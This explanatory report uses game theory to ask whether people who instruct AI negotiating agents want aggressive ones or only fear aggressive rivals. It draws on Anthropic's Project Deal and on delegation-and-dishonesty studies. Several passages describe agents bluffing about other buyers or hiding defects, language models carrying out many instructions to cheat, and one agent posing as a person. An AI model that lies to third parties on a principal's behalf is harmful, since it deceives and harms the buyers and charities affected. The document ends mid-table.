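# Do users of AI agents want aggressive agents, or only fear facing them? Telling assurance preferences from dilemma preferences

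## Two reasons for wanting an aggressive agent

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person or firm without step-by-step instruction. Economists call that person or firm the *principal*. Some tasks set the agent against other people, such as haggling over a price, bidding for a contract or disputing a bill. A principal who hands over a negotiation has to decide how hard the agent may push, and may want it to push very hard. Some principals want an aggressive agent only as protection, because everybody else seems to have one, and would give it up once the danger had gone. Others would want one even if nobody else had one. It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of principal someone is.

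Suppose Ana and Ben sell secondhand bicycles on the same website. Each has an AI agent that haggles with buyers. Most buyers write to both sellers, so Ana and Ben are *rivals*, meaning principals whose agents compete or bargain with each other. An *aggressive agent* uses tactics that harm others whenever those tactics help its principal. It might falsely claim that another buyer is on the way, press for an answer within the hour, or not mention a crack in the frame. A *restrained agent* avoids such tactics even when they would get a better price. It can still refuse a low offer or point out that the tyres are new.

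Both sellers have switched their agents to aggressive. Ana did so because she has seen what Ben's agent writes to buyers, and she would switch back if she could count on him to do the same. Ben would keep his agent aggressive even if Ana switched hers back, because he sees an honest rival mainly as a chance to win more customers. Their settings alone don't show this difference.

### What each outcome is worth

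One rival and two settings give four possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, uses a letter for each outcome's value to the principal. T is the value of being aggressive alone, R the value when both are restrained, P the value when both are aggressive, and S the value of being restrained alone. The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). For Ana, T is what she gets when her agent's bluffs draw buyers away from an honest Ben, and S is what she gets when the roles are reversed. P is lower than R for both sellers because buyers who have met a few phantom bidders stop believing what they are told, haggle for longer and often give up.

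The rest of this report relies mainly on two payoff differences. The *greed gap*, T minus R, is the gain from aggression when rivals are restrained. The *fear gap*, P minus S, is the loss that aggression avoids when rivals are aggressive.

A principal with *assurance preferences*, such as Ana, ranks R above T and P above S. The greed gap is negative and the fear gap positive, so she wants restraint if rivals are restrained and aggression if they are not. A principal with *dilemma preferences*, such as Ben, ranks T above R, R above P, and P above S. Both gaps are positive, so he wants aggression whatever his rivals do, though he would still rather see all agents restrained than all aggressive. A principal with *deadlock preferences* also wants aggression whatever rivals do, but would rather see all agents aggressive than all restrained. A seller might have these preferences if his bicycles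 sell only when buyers are pressured, or if he enjoys hard bargaining.

| Preferences | Choice if rivals are restrained | Choice if rivals are aggressive | Which is better, all restrained or all aggressive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | restraint | aggression | all restrained |
| Dilemma | aggression | aggression | all restrained |
| Deadlock | aggression | aggression | all aggressive |

One entry in the table needs a qualification. A person could rank R above T and P above S without ranking R above P, because she could like matching her rivals and like matching them in aggression best. The standard accounts of assurance therefore also require R to be above P, as it is for Ana.

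### Sen's two games

The dilemma ordering is named after a story about two prisoners. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the underlying game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story. In the version in Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), the police question two accomplices separately. If one talks and the other stays silent, the talker goes free and the other serves ten years. If both talk, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. Talking shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so two prisoners who care only about their own sentences both talk, and each serves five years instead of one.

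The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this situation from one that looks very like it. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) set up two games with many players to study how much a society should save and invest for later generations. Karbowski (2016), in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*, reports that writers on the subject often confused the two games.

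In the game Sen called the *isolation paradox*, each player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but each does better if all cooperate than if all defect. With two players this is the prisoner's dilemma. Sen's *assurance problem* is the same except that each player prefers to cooperate when all the others do. Hammond (2008) makes the same comparison in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, using notation that tracks the share of players who cooperate, and finds the two games identical except where that share reaches 100 percent.

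That small change alters the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The isolation paradox has only one, in which everybody defects. The assurance problem has two, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which everybody defects, and all players prefer the first. They can still end up in the second, because a player who doubts that the others will cooperate does best to defect. So a market full of aggressive agents can be an equilibrium for either kind of principal, and it doesn't prove that the people in it want to exploit anyone.

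The two-player assurance game is also called the *stag hunt*, after a passage in Rousseau. Hunters who work together can encircle a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a small but safe meal and opens a gap through which the stag escapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition ranks R above both T and P, and both of those above S. It leaves open how T compares with P, and authors rank them differently. In the best-known payoff table they are equal, because a hunter gets the same hare whatever the other hunter does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in his book *The Stag Hunt*, also counts the variant in which hunting hare goes slightly better when the other hunter is after the stag. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a conference paper on collective action, ranks the payoffs of an assurance game R, T, P, S. Ana has the same ranking. She would sell somewhat more by bluffing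 alone than by bluffing in a market of bluffers, and she is an assurance type only because she would prefer that nobody bluffed.

Amadae describes several prisoners, two of whom face the same jail terms and both confess, but for different reasons. The Assurance Seeker would stay silent if sure that the partner would too, but confesses for fear of serving ten years alone. Homo Strategicus confesses because it is better whatever the partner does. The confession alone therefore doesn't show which type a prisoner is. Amadae adds that a full guarantee of the other's cooperation would stop the Assurance Seeker from defecting, but not a player in a true dilemma.

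### The threshold belief

Ana rarely knows how Ben has set his agent, so she has to act on a belief. Let p be the chance, in her view, that her rivals are restrained. If she chooses aggression she can expect pT + (1 − p)P, and if she chooses restraint, pR + (1 − p)S. Aggression is the better bet when the difference between these two sums is above zero:

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) > 0

The greed gap counts in proportion to the chance that rivals are restrained, and the fear gap in proportion to the chance that they are not. For a principal with dilemma or deadlock preferences both gaps are positive, so the sum is positive for every p and the belief makes no difference to the choice. For a principal with assurance preferences the greed gap is negative. The sum then shrinks as p grows, and it reaches zero where p(R − T) = (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the *threshold belief*, which is how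 likely rivals' restraint must seem before such a principal chooses restraint:

threshold = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Suppose Ana values the outcomes at R = 6, T = 4, P = 2 and S = −2. Her fear gap is 4 and she prefers R to T by 2, so her threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or 2/3. Ben's values are the same except that T = 8. His greed gap is +2, so he has no threshold.

| | T | R | P | S | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 |
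|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | aggressive (expects 3, against 2 for restraint) | restrained (expects 5.2, against 3.8 for aggression) |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 2 | −2 | aggressive (expects 5, against 2 for restraint) | aggressive (expects 7.4, against 5.2 for restraint) |

At even odds both choose aggression, and at p = 0.9 only Ben does. Between those two beliefs nothing about Ana's wishes has changed.

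The threshold depends on the ratio of the two differences, and it rises quickly when a lone restrained seller has a lot to lose. If Ben's bluffing agent could ruin Ana's whole season, so that S fell to −10, her fear gap would be 12 and her threshold 12/14, about 0.86. She would then behave as Ben does in almost any market she is likely to meet, even though she has no wish to take advantage of him.

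If Ana has no idea what her rivals will choose, one proposed principle is to treat both possibilities as equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt player who follows this principle should defect if T + P is greater than R + S, which is equivalent to the threshold being above one half. Ana's sums are 6 and 4, so she should choose the aggressive agent. A more cautious principle, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is better. Since S is the worst outcome in a stag hunt, maximin always favors aggression there. According to the entry, maximin is better suited to games in which the other player gains from one's losses. A rival who also prefers R has no reason to want Ana to do badly. Still, plenty of people with assurance preferences will pick the aggressive agent because they don't know what their rivals will choose.

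The orderings depend only on which outcomes are better or worse, but the threshold also depends on how much better they are, so numbers like Ana's have to show more than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) traces the usual measure to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the strength of people's preferences from their choices between lotteries. Likewise, if Ana is indifferent between the two settings when the chance of restraint is 2/3, the fear gap matters twice as much to her as her preference for R over T.

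More rivals make restraint harder. In Sen's assurance problem, cooperation is best only if everybody else cooperates, so with ten rivals p becomes the chance that all ten are restrained. If Ana treats their choices as independent, she must think each rival about 96 percent likely to be restrained for p to reach 2/3. With a hundred rivals, the figure is about 99.6 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes a similar case, a lake that a single polluter can spoil, and remarks that if each neighbour is as likely as not to cooperate, only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

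Sen's condition is probably stricter than most people's actual attitude. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account the encyclopedia's entry on ethics summarises, holds that people follow a social norm when they expect a large enough share of others to follow it and think enough of them expect the same in return. How large that share must be varies from person to person. On that view, Ana could put up with a few bluffers if they made up a small enough share of the market. The logic of her choice would stay the same, but the problem of many rivals would be much less hopeless than the independent-odds arithmetic suggests.

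### Why both sellers would vote for a ban

Suppose the website's owners ask their sellers to vote on a rule against false bidders, artificial deadlines and hidden defects, and can enforce it on every agent. Without the rule, everyone expects agents to stay as aggressive as they are now. Ana and Ben both compare 6 with 2 and vote yes. T, the only value on which they differ, does not affect their votes because nobody can be aggressive alone under the rule.

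Ben's vote for the rule is consistent with the preferences he already had. He would like the rule to bind everybody, and would like it even better if it exempted him. A seller with deadlock preferences votes no, so a vote helps identify that type. But in a market like this one, it does not distinguish assurance preferences from dilemma preferences.

Ben and Ana may vote differently when rivals already seem well behaved. If Ben thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they will be restrained without any rule, he can expect 7.4 by staying aggressive, which beats the 6 he would get under a ban, so he should vote no. With his values, the tipping point is p = 2/3. Ana should vote yes whatever she believes, since no outcome is worth more to her than 6. But Ben's no would not distinguish him from a seller with deadlock preferences, and in the rough market, where people are most likely to call for a rule,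 he and Ana would both vote yes.

The example also assumes that people will obey the rule. *Assuring Cooperation* argues that an authority has power only if enough people expect others to heed it, and that a group facing a new rule is therefore in an assurance game, whatever game it was in before. Ana would vote for an unenforced rule and then break it if she thought others were breaking it, while Ben would break it in any case.

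Choosing an aggressive agent while rivals are aggressive is just as uninformative, because the fear gap is positive for all three types. Ana and Ben can be told apart in the *all-restrained case*, in which every rival's agent is restrained, whether in fact or by supposition. There p equals 1, so the fear gap drops out of the choice rule and only the greed gap is left. Ana switches to restraint because it gives her 6 rather than 4, while Ben stays with aggression because it gives him 8 rather than 6.

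That choice alone isn't enough to identify a person's preferences. Someone who would never let an agent bluff, however badly others behaved, would also choose restraint in the all-restrained case, and only the choice against aggressive rivals would distinguish them from Ana. Someone who chooses aggression in the all-restrained case may have dilemma or deadlock preferences, depending on how they rank R and P.

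Real markets also seldom offer the all-restrained case, and people may not believe a promise of it. If somebody tells Ana that her rivals are all restrained and she thinks the probability of this is only 0.6, she will pick the aggressive agent, and an observer who assumes she believed the promise will group her with Ben. A researcher can avoid this problem with the strategy method, in which people commit to a choice for each thing their rivals might do before they learn what the rivals did.

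### Money is not the same as value

The letters T, R, P and S stand for how much a person values an outcome, all things considered, rather than what they earn from it, so Ana and Ben could earn the same amount and still value the outcomes differently. Suppose the four outcomes bring each of them 80, 60, 20 and −20 euros a week, in the order T, R, P, S. In money, both are in a prisoner's dilemma. Ben cares only about money, so his values follow his earnings. Ana dislikes taking customers from a seller who plays fair, which lowers the value of T for her from 8 to 4, but she has no such objection when the rival bluffs. She is therefore in an assurance game, even though her earnings are the same as Ben's.

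People like Ana are not unusual. Gintis (2005), introducing a symposium on behavioural research in game theory, wrote that people care about other players' payoffs and the process of play as well as their own payoffs. Such concerns can change one game into another in more than one way. Suppose a seller dislikes bluffing, whoever the rival is, and this dislike takes 3 off her payoff whenever she bluffs. T falls to 5 and P to −1, while R and S stay at 6 and −2. She now has assurance preferences with a threshold of one half. A dislike smaller than 2 would leave her in the dilemma, and one larger than 4 would make her restrained whatever her rivals did. Dislikes between 2 and 4 produce assurance preferences because the fear gap in money is larger than the greed gap. If the greed gap were larger, no fixed dislike of bluffing could produce them.

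Hammond considers such changes because, he argues, a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem. One candidate is "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the satisfaction people take in giving. Hammond models it by letting players count their own cooperation for more than its real share of the total. Taken literally, his formula favours cooperation when few others cooperate and adds nothing when all of them do, which is the opposite of what would fit someone like Ana. Hammond says the more direct route is to raise the value of cooperating when everyone cooperates. Ana's scruple has the same effect by lowering the value of defecting in that case.

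Amadae objects more broadly to how game theorists treat the prisoners. They assume that only jail time matters, and she doubts that motives such as commitment or principle fit into a calculation of outcomes at all. If she is right, some people's restraint has no threshold to measure, and fitting four numbers to them would misdescribe them. For people whose reasons do depend on outcomes, the objection implies only that the payoffs in money do not settle their type. Inferring type from money can go wrong in either direction. For example, a seller who enjoys beating an honest rival may have dilemma preferences even where bluffing earns slightly less than fair dealing.

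Known sums of money are still useful to a researcher because they show how much restraint costs. If Ana is sure that every rival's agent is restrained, and she gives up 20 euros a week to keep hers restrained too, then she ranks R above T, even though T is higher in the table of earnings.

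## What users have told their agents to do

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employee volunteers in its San Francisco office traded their belongings through AI agents. Each had $100 to spend, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus or minus whatever their agent had earned or spent. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and the volunteers could not step in.

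The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In the only real run, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them. The other three runs were only for study, so nobody had to honour their deals. The four runs produced 782 deals in total.

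### Nice colleagues and hard bargainers

One participant, Mark, told the interviewer that the buyers would be his coworkers, so "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". He also wanted to help other people take up hobbies. Another, Brian, told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

To find out whether such instructions made a difference, Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those participants' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but if the instructions did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about four times in ten (p = 0.43). The items they sold went for roughly $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1, which was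 not statistically significant either. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which chance could also easily explain.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. For the same item, a seller with an Opus agent got $2.68 more, and a buyer with one paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. In one case an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

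The comparison between models is stronger than the comparison between instructions because Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results under both. People chose their own instructions, and those who ask for hard bargaining may own different things or care less about selling them. Fewer than four in ten items sold in the real run, so an extra 5.2 percentage points from hard bargaining would be worth having if the effect were real. Anthropic's estimate of how much Opus helped an item to sell was only slightly larger, at 6.6 points, and it wasn't statistically significant either. Any benefit from the instructions was too small or too uneven to detect among 69 people, which doesn't show that instructions are useless.

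Other researchers have found that instructions do matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, but when there was a deal, dominant agents claimed more of the value and warm ones less. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) likewise found that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the instructions helped explain how well their agents did, although the agents had no information about them. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat at odds with theirs.

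The competition is weaker evidence of what people want than the instructions from Anthropic employees, who were trading their own things. Its organisers gave prizes for claiming value, creating value, leaving a good impression and finishing quickly, so a contestant who wrote a dominant agent may simply have thought that dominance would win.

The participants also had to guess what would work, because they gave their instructions before any agent had made an offer. The results wouldn't have taught them much either. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. People rated the fairness of deals almost identically whichever model had made them. If they couldn't tell a strong agent from a weak one by its deals, they would probably find it just as hard to tell whether aggression had helped.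 The values of T, R, P and S behind a principal's instructions are therefore expectations, which may be far from the actual payoffs in the market.

### One instruction, three unknowns

Suppose Brian's instruction counts as a request for an aggressive agent. This is a generous reading, because a restrained agent could also make a low first offer, which need not involve a bluff. By the choice rule, the weighted sum of his greed gap and fear gap is then above zero. That inequality has three unknowns, the two gaps and his belief, so people with very different gaps and beliefs can satisfy it.

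| Principal | Greed gap | Fear gap | Chance that rivals are restrained | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, unsure of her rivals | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ana, trusting but with far more to lose | −2 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

All three ask for an aggressive agent. The second Ana is as confident in her rivals as Ben is in his, so even someone who knew both their beliefs could not tell them apart by this one instruction.

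A request for restraint is more informative. It means that the sum is below zero, which can't happen when both gaps are positive, so in this model it rules out dilemma and deadlock preferences. The user could still have assurance preferences combined with enough trust, or could prefer restraint whatever others did. The user could also have what game theorists call chicken preferences, and would then bluff against honest rivals but back down from aggressive ones, because a clash of two bluffers is the outcome they like least.

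By this reasoning, Mark's instruction is more informative than Brian's, but only about the market he was in. His buyers were colleagues he would see at lunch. Losing some of their good opinion, like a seller's fixed dislike of bluffing, could by itself make him ask for restraint. He might give his agent quite different orders if he were selling to strangers. His wish to help people with their hobbies might carry over better, since it doesn't depend on who is watching.

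Anthropic interviewed participants about goods, prices and style, but did not record what they expected of their colleagues' agents. No rule restrained the other agents in any of the four runs, so nobody had to choose an agent for a market where all the others were restrained. The company did vary which model represented participants' rivals, but it did so secretly, after everyone had given their instructions. It also says that it did not try to make the market especially competitive. Participants were trading with $100 of the company's money and selling things they no longer wanted, so most can't have had much to fear from a colleague's aggressive agent.

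### Cheating with nobody to beat

When users face no rival, fear of one can't explain what they tell their agents to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran experiments without a rival in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), though their aim was to find out whether people ask machines to cheat more readily than they cheat themselves. In the first of their main studies, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point that they, or a machine acting for them, reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

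The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four ways of reporting. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Among those who wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each roll, about 75 percent were. A third group chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. In a second study, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate at all. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

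In two later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. In the first, which again used die rolls, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. In the second, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then told an agent how much of this income to declare for tax, knowing that 35 percent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machine agents to declare about 83 percent of the income and human agents 85 percent.

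Participants had no competitors in any of these tasks. Their pay depended on their own report, and the cost of a lie fell on the researchers or the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues note that die rolling and tax evasion have no social component. Without a rival, T and P are the same outcome, and so are R and S. The two gaps therefore both equal the overall value of the lie to the principal, and beliefs about rivals don't affect them. Somebody who asks for a lie here can't be guarding against another person's lies. At most, people might excuse their own cheating by supposing that everyone cheats.

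An older result points the same way. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so here too the principal has nothing to fear. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that principals who could choose someone to divide the money for them tended to pick the agents who gave away least. Similarly, Köbis and colleagues found that principals who could choose an agent by its past die-roll reports favoured dishonest agents, whether human or machine.

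Some people want an agent that lies for them even when there is nothing to defend against. This doesn't show that they have dilemma preferences in a market. Ana's scruple about honest sellers doesn't apply in a die-roll task, where the loser is a research budget, so she might report ten sixes and still want a restrained agent once her rivals had one. The tax task comes closer because the loser is a charity that participants strongly supported, but a charity isn't a competitor who has kept to the rules at some cost. Conversely, a seller who enjoys winning might behave worse in a real contest than he would over a few cents.

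The spread from 95 percent honest to 15 percent is a reason for caution in inferring preferences from instructions. People were randomly assigned to interfaces, so the groups should have cared about money and honesty to much the same degree. The interfaces differed in how plainly a person had to ask for the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that a dial or a set of examples lets people obtain dishonest reports without spelling out a dishonest instruction. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Even so, an app with a slider from "friendly" to "tough" would probably record more users as aggressive than one that asked them to type out the bluff.

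### Surveys, and the tough stranger

Recent surveys of what people want from AI mostly don't cover rivals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted people's wishes into categories and found that truthfulness was the most common, at 49 percent. Eighteen percent objected to AI that sways its users' opinions. But these wishes concern AI in general, and a seller can want an assistant that never lies to him but does lie to his buyers.

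Market researchers tend to ask which jobs people would hand over to AI. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 322 American consumers in January 2026 and found that at most 11 percent would let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap things such as household supplies, while 31 percent would let it narrow down their options for those supplies. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive describes a survey of 18,000 consumers by IBM and the National Retail Federation, in which the most popular kind of agent was a deal hunter that watches prices and applies discounts. That preference doesn't show which tactics people would accept from an agent seeking a bargain.

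In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded chips in groups of three, with AI help that suggested moves, commented on the player's own ideas or played for them. About 44 percent preferred the version that suggested moves, and 19 percent preferred the one that played for them. Although the players faced real opponents, these preferences don't show whether people want aggressive agents or only fear facing them. People were choosing how much control to give the AI rather than which tactics it should use, and all three members of a group got the same kind of help at the same time, so each person's rivals changed along with their own options. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

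*Welcome to the Real World* (2018) is an older study that did vary the other side's agent. Mell, Lucas and Gratch told online workers to imagine that they had just bought software that could negotiate for them. The participants rated 17 tactics, including making an extreme opening demand, hiding one's priorities, feigning anger and misrepresenting one's goals, on a scale from "I would never authorize this" to "I would certainly authorize this". They then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with a computer agent and rated the tactics again.

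The researchers randomly assigned each participant to negotiate with one of four agents. Two agents were tough, demanding nearly everything at first and conceding slowly, while the other two made fair offers throughout. One agent of each kind was polite and the other rude. None of them lied or held back information when asked. Among the 225 people who passed the researchers' checks, those who had met a tough agent became more willing to authorise deception, while rudeness made no significant difference. The British Psychological Society adds in its summary that meeting a fair agent lowered people's willingness to deceive.

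Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) report a version with real money in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. People instructed an agent, negotiated with somebody else's agent, and could then revise their instructions before their own agent negotiated. A tough opponent again made them more willing to have their agent lie and manipulate emotions. In an earlier study in the same series, people with negative past experiences of negotiation also endorsed deception more. The researchers suggest that these people may have learned new tactics, may be retaliating, or may have come to expect the worst of negotiators.

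Each reason bears differently on whether users act from fear or greed. Someone who comes to expect the worst has a lower p, which pushes a person with assurance preferences towards aggression. Retaliation also fits assurance preferences, if the person would repay restraint with restraint. Learning fits either type, because a person with dilemma preferences who had never thought of making an extreme demand would want to make one after seeing it done. This is plausible here because the tough agents scored about 37 points on average, against 32 for the fair ones. People who faced tough agents scored about 25, against 30 for those who faced fair ones.

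The fall after a fair opponent is harder to explain as learning a new trick, and it suggests that some people's wish for a deceptive agent depends on what they expect to meet. But meeting one fair stranger doesn't guarantee that the next will be fair, so even these people were not in the all-restrained case. The results are also averages, which can fall while a sizeable minority still authorises every trick on the list. People like Ben would be in that minority.

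### Silent prisoners

Economists have long treated choice as the test of preference. On this approach, called revealed preference, a person who takes an apple when he could have had an orange shows that he doesn't prefer the orange. Sen objected to it in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), six years after he set out the assurance problem. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma.

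Sen imagined two prisoners who have the usual preferences but also each follow a rule against letting the other down, whatever the consequences for himself. Neither confesses, and both get light sentences. In Sen's example, the prisoners still rank the outcomes as they do in the standard story, but they stay silent because they follow the rule instead of calculating from that ranking. An economist who knew only their behaviour would wrongly conclude that each prefers silence to confession.

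This makes a request for restraint weaker evidence of assurance preferences. Mark may have had dilemma preferences and liked the extra money more, but asked for a friendly agent because that is how one treats colleagues. Amadae's Assurance Seeker is the opposite case, a prisoner who would rather cooperate but confesses out of fear. A user's request for restraint or aggression therefore may not reveal which preferences they have.

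A defender of revealed preference can answer that the rule is one of the prisoner's preferences. If T stands for the value of an outcome all things considered, then a man who would never betray a partner puts a low value on T, and the puzzle disappears. This often predicts what he will do next as long as the rule holds, but it works less well when small changes in circumstances loosen the rule. Typing an instruction to lie and turning a dial towards profit lead to much the same false report, yet far fewer of the people Köbis and colleagues studied would type the instruction. Somebody who would turn the dial but refuses to type the instruction doesn't put one fixed value on the result.

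Sen concluded that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning about preferences by asking people or by introspection, and had underrated the difficulty of learning about them from behaviour alone. With principals and their agents, it makes sense to ask first what they expect of their rivals.

### What usage logs would need

Companies that run AI agents could log far more instructions than Anthropic collected in one office. They would have to log the instructions themselves, because an agent's conduct doesn't reliably show what it was told to do. During Project Deal, one agent arranging a day out with somebody's dog chatted about moving into a new home, which Anthropic attributes to Claude playing the part of a person online. Agents can also refuse instructions. In the die-roll studies of Köbis and colleagues, language models that are now several generations old carried out about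 95 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, but in the tax studies they carried out only about 60 percent, and explicit prohibitions cut the rate further. A transcript may therefore contain bluffs that the user never asked for, or lack bluffs that the user did ask for.

The logs would also need to record what each principal believed about rivals when giving the instruction. An app could ask, for instance, how many of ten competing sellers probably let their agents bluff. Two choices by the same person can then be enough to identify their type. Suppose Ana chooses aggression when she thinks the chance of restraint is 0.5, and restraint when she thinks it is 0.9. The weighted sum of her fear and greed gaps is then positive at 0.5 and negative at 0.9. Because the sum is linear in her belief, it must also be positive at 0, where it equals her fear gap, and negative at 1, where it equals her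 greed gap. This makes her an assurance type, as long as neither gap changed between the two choices.

If she chooses aggression both times, the log doesn't show whether she has no threshold, like Ben, or one above 0.9, like the version of Ana in the table who has far more to lose. Only choices she makes when nearly certain that her rivals will hold back could show which is true, and in a rough market nobody has reason to be that certain.

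The condition that the gaps stay the same is the hardest to meet. Suppose Ana moves from the bicycle website to a neighbourhood sales group, expects more honesty there and switches her agent to restraint. Being caught in a bluff would also be worse for her there, because the buyers know where she lives. The log would show a restrained agent and a higher p, but the higher p might not have affected her decision.

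To avoid this, something external has to change how restrained the rivals' agents are without changing Ana's own situation. An experimenter could restrain those agents directly. In ordinary use, something similar would happen if the company that supplies most of her rivals' agents released an update that stopped them from inventing other buyers, while Ana's own supplier changed nothing. Researchers could then compare users in her position with users whose rivals mostly had agents from other companies. Ana would have to hear about the update and believe that it worked, and the log would have to show both. If she then switched her agent to restraint while Ben left his on aggressive, the difference in their preferences would appear in their settings.

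## Asking for a reply to each possible move

With the *strategy method*, an experimenter can learn how users would respond to restrained rivals without finding a market in which every rival's agent is restrained. Ana would say how to set her agent if Ben's is restrained and how to set it if Ben's is aggressive. Once Ben's setting was known, the matching answer would take effect. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, credit the method to the German economist Reinhard Selten, who published it in 1967.

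With the strategy method, people state a decision for every possible situation, including those that rarely arise, whereas in ordinary play a researcher sees only the one decision each person makes in the situation that happens to arise. Any of the answers may determine a person's earnings, so people have a reason to think about each one.

### Two replies from each person

The simplest use of the strategy method is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which one player moves first and the other replies. Cooperating corresponds to using a restrained agent, and defecting to using an aggressive one. Each participant commits to one reply to cooperation and one to defection.

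Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, ran such a game with 160 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. If the first mover defected, both players got 10 points. If the first mover cooperated, the second mover could cooperate, giving each player 14, or defect, getting 17 and leaving the first mover with 7. In most sessions a point was worth a pound. The money payoffs were therefore T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7.

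A second mover replying to cooperation knows what the other player did and chooses between £17 for defecting and £14 for cooperating. This is the all-restrained case, so the reply shows the sign of the greed gap, whatever the student believes about other people. A student who cooperates gives up £3 so that the other player gets £14 instead of £7, and so values R above T. In this experiment, 54 percent cooperated.

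Blanco and colleagues left out the reply to defection because, in three earlier experiments, between 94 and 96 percent of second movers had answered defection with defection. Without that reply, a researcher can't tell a person like Ana from somebody who would cooperate regardless. Miettinen and colleagues asked 96 students in Zürich for both replies in 2003. Each student also chose a first move. The researchers paired the students anonymously and rolled a die to decide whose first move and whose replies would count. Students earned 27.70 Swiss francs on average, including 10 francs for turning up.

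| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Label | Preferences it fits | Students | Cooperated when moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | defect | conditional cooperator | assurance | 36 (38%) | 92% |
| defect | defect | unconditional defector | dilemma or deadlock | 45 (47%) | 29% |
| cooperate | cooperate | unconditional cooperator | restraint whatever rivals do | 9 (9%) | 78% |
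| defect | cooperate | mismatcher | chicken | 6 (6%) | 17% |

A *conditional cooperator* cooperates if others do, even when defecting would pay more. About two in five of the Zürich students were conditional cooperators, and nearly half would have defected whatever the other player did. Similar shares returned cooperation in the two places, 47 percent in Zürich and 54 percent at Royal Holloway. If users of AI agents were like these students, a market would contain many Anas and many Bens. But the students were acting for themselves, over small sums, and the earlier die-roll experiments showed how far people's honesty can shift once they hand a task to a machine.

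### What first moves hide

The first mover is in a different position. At Royal Holloway, a first mover who cooperated got 14 or 7, depending on the reply. One who defected got 10 for certain, because the researchers had settled that defection would meet with defection. A first mover therefore could not get 17 at all. From that seat the game is a stag hunt, with 10 as the hare. Cooperating pays better on average if the chance p of a cooperative reply satisfies

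14p + 7(1 − p) > 10

which means that p must be above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Even Ben, who cares only about money, should cooperate as first mover if he thinks half the others will return it. He would then defect when it was his turn to reply. Blanco and colleagues point out that the sequence separates the two motives, with fear at work in the first move and greed in the second.

Since every student played both roles, it is possible to look up how the students who defected first would have replied to cooperation.

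| Students | Defected when moving first | Of these, would have returned cooperation |
|---|---|---|
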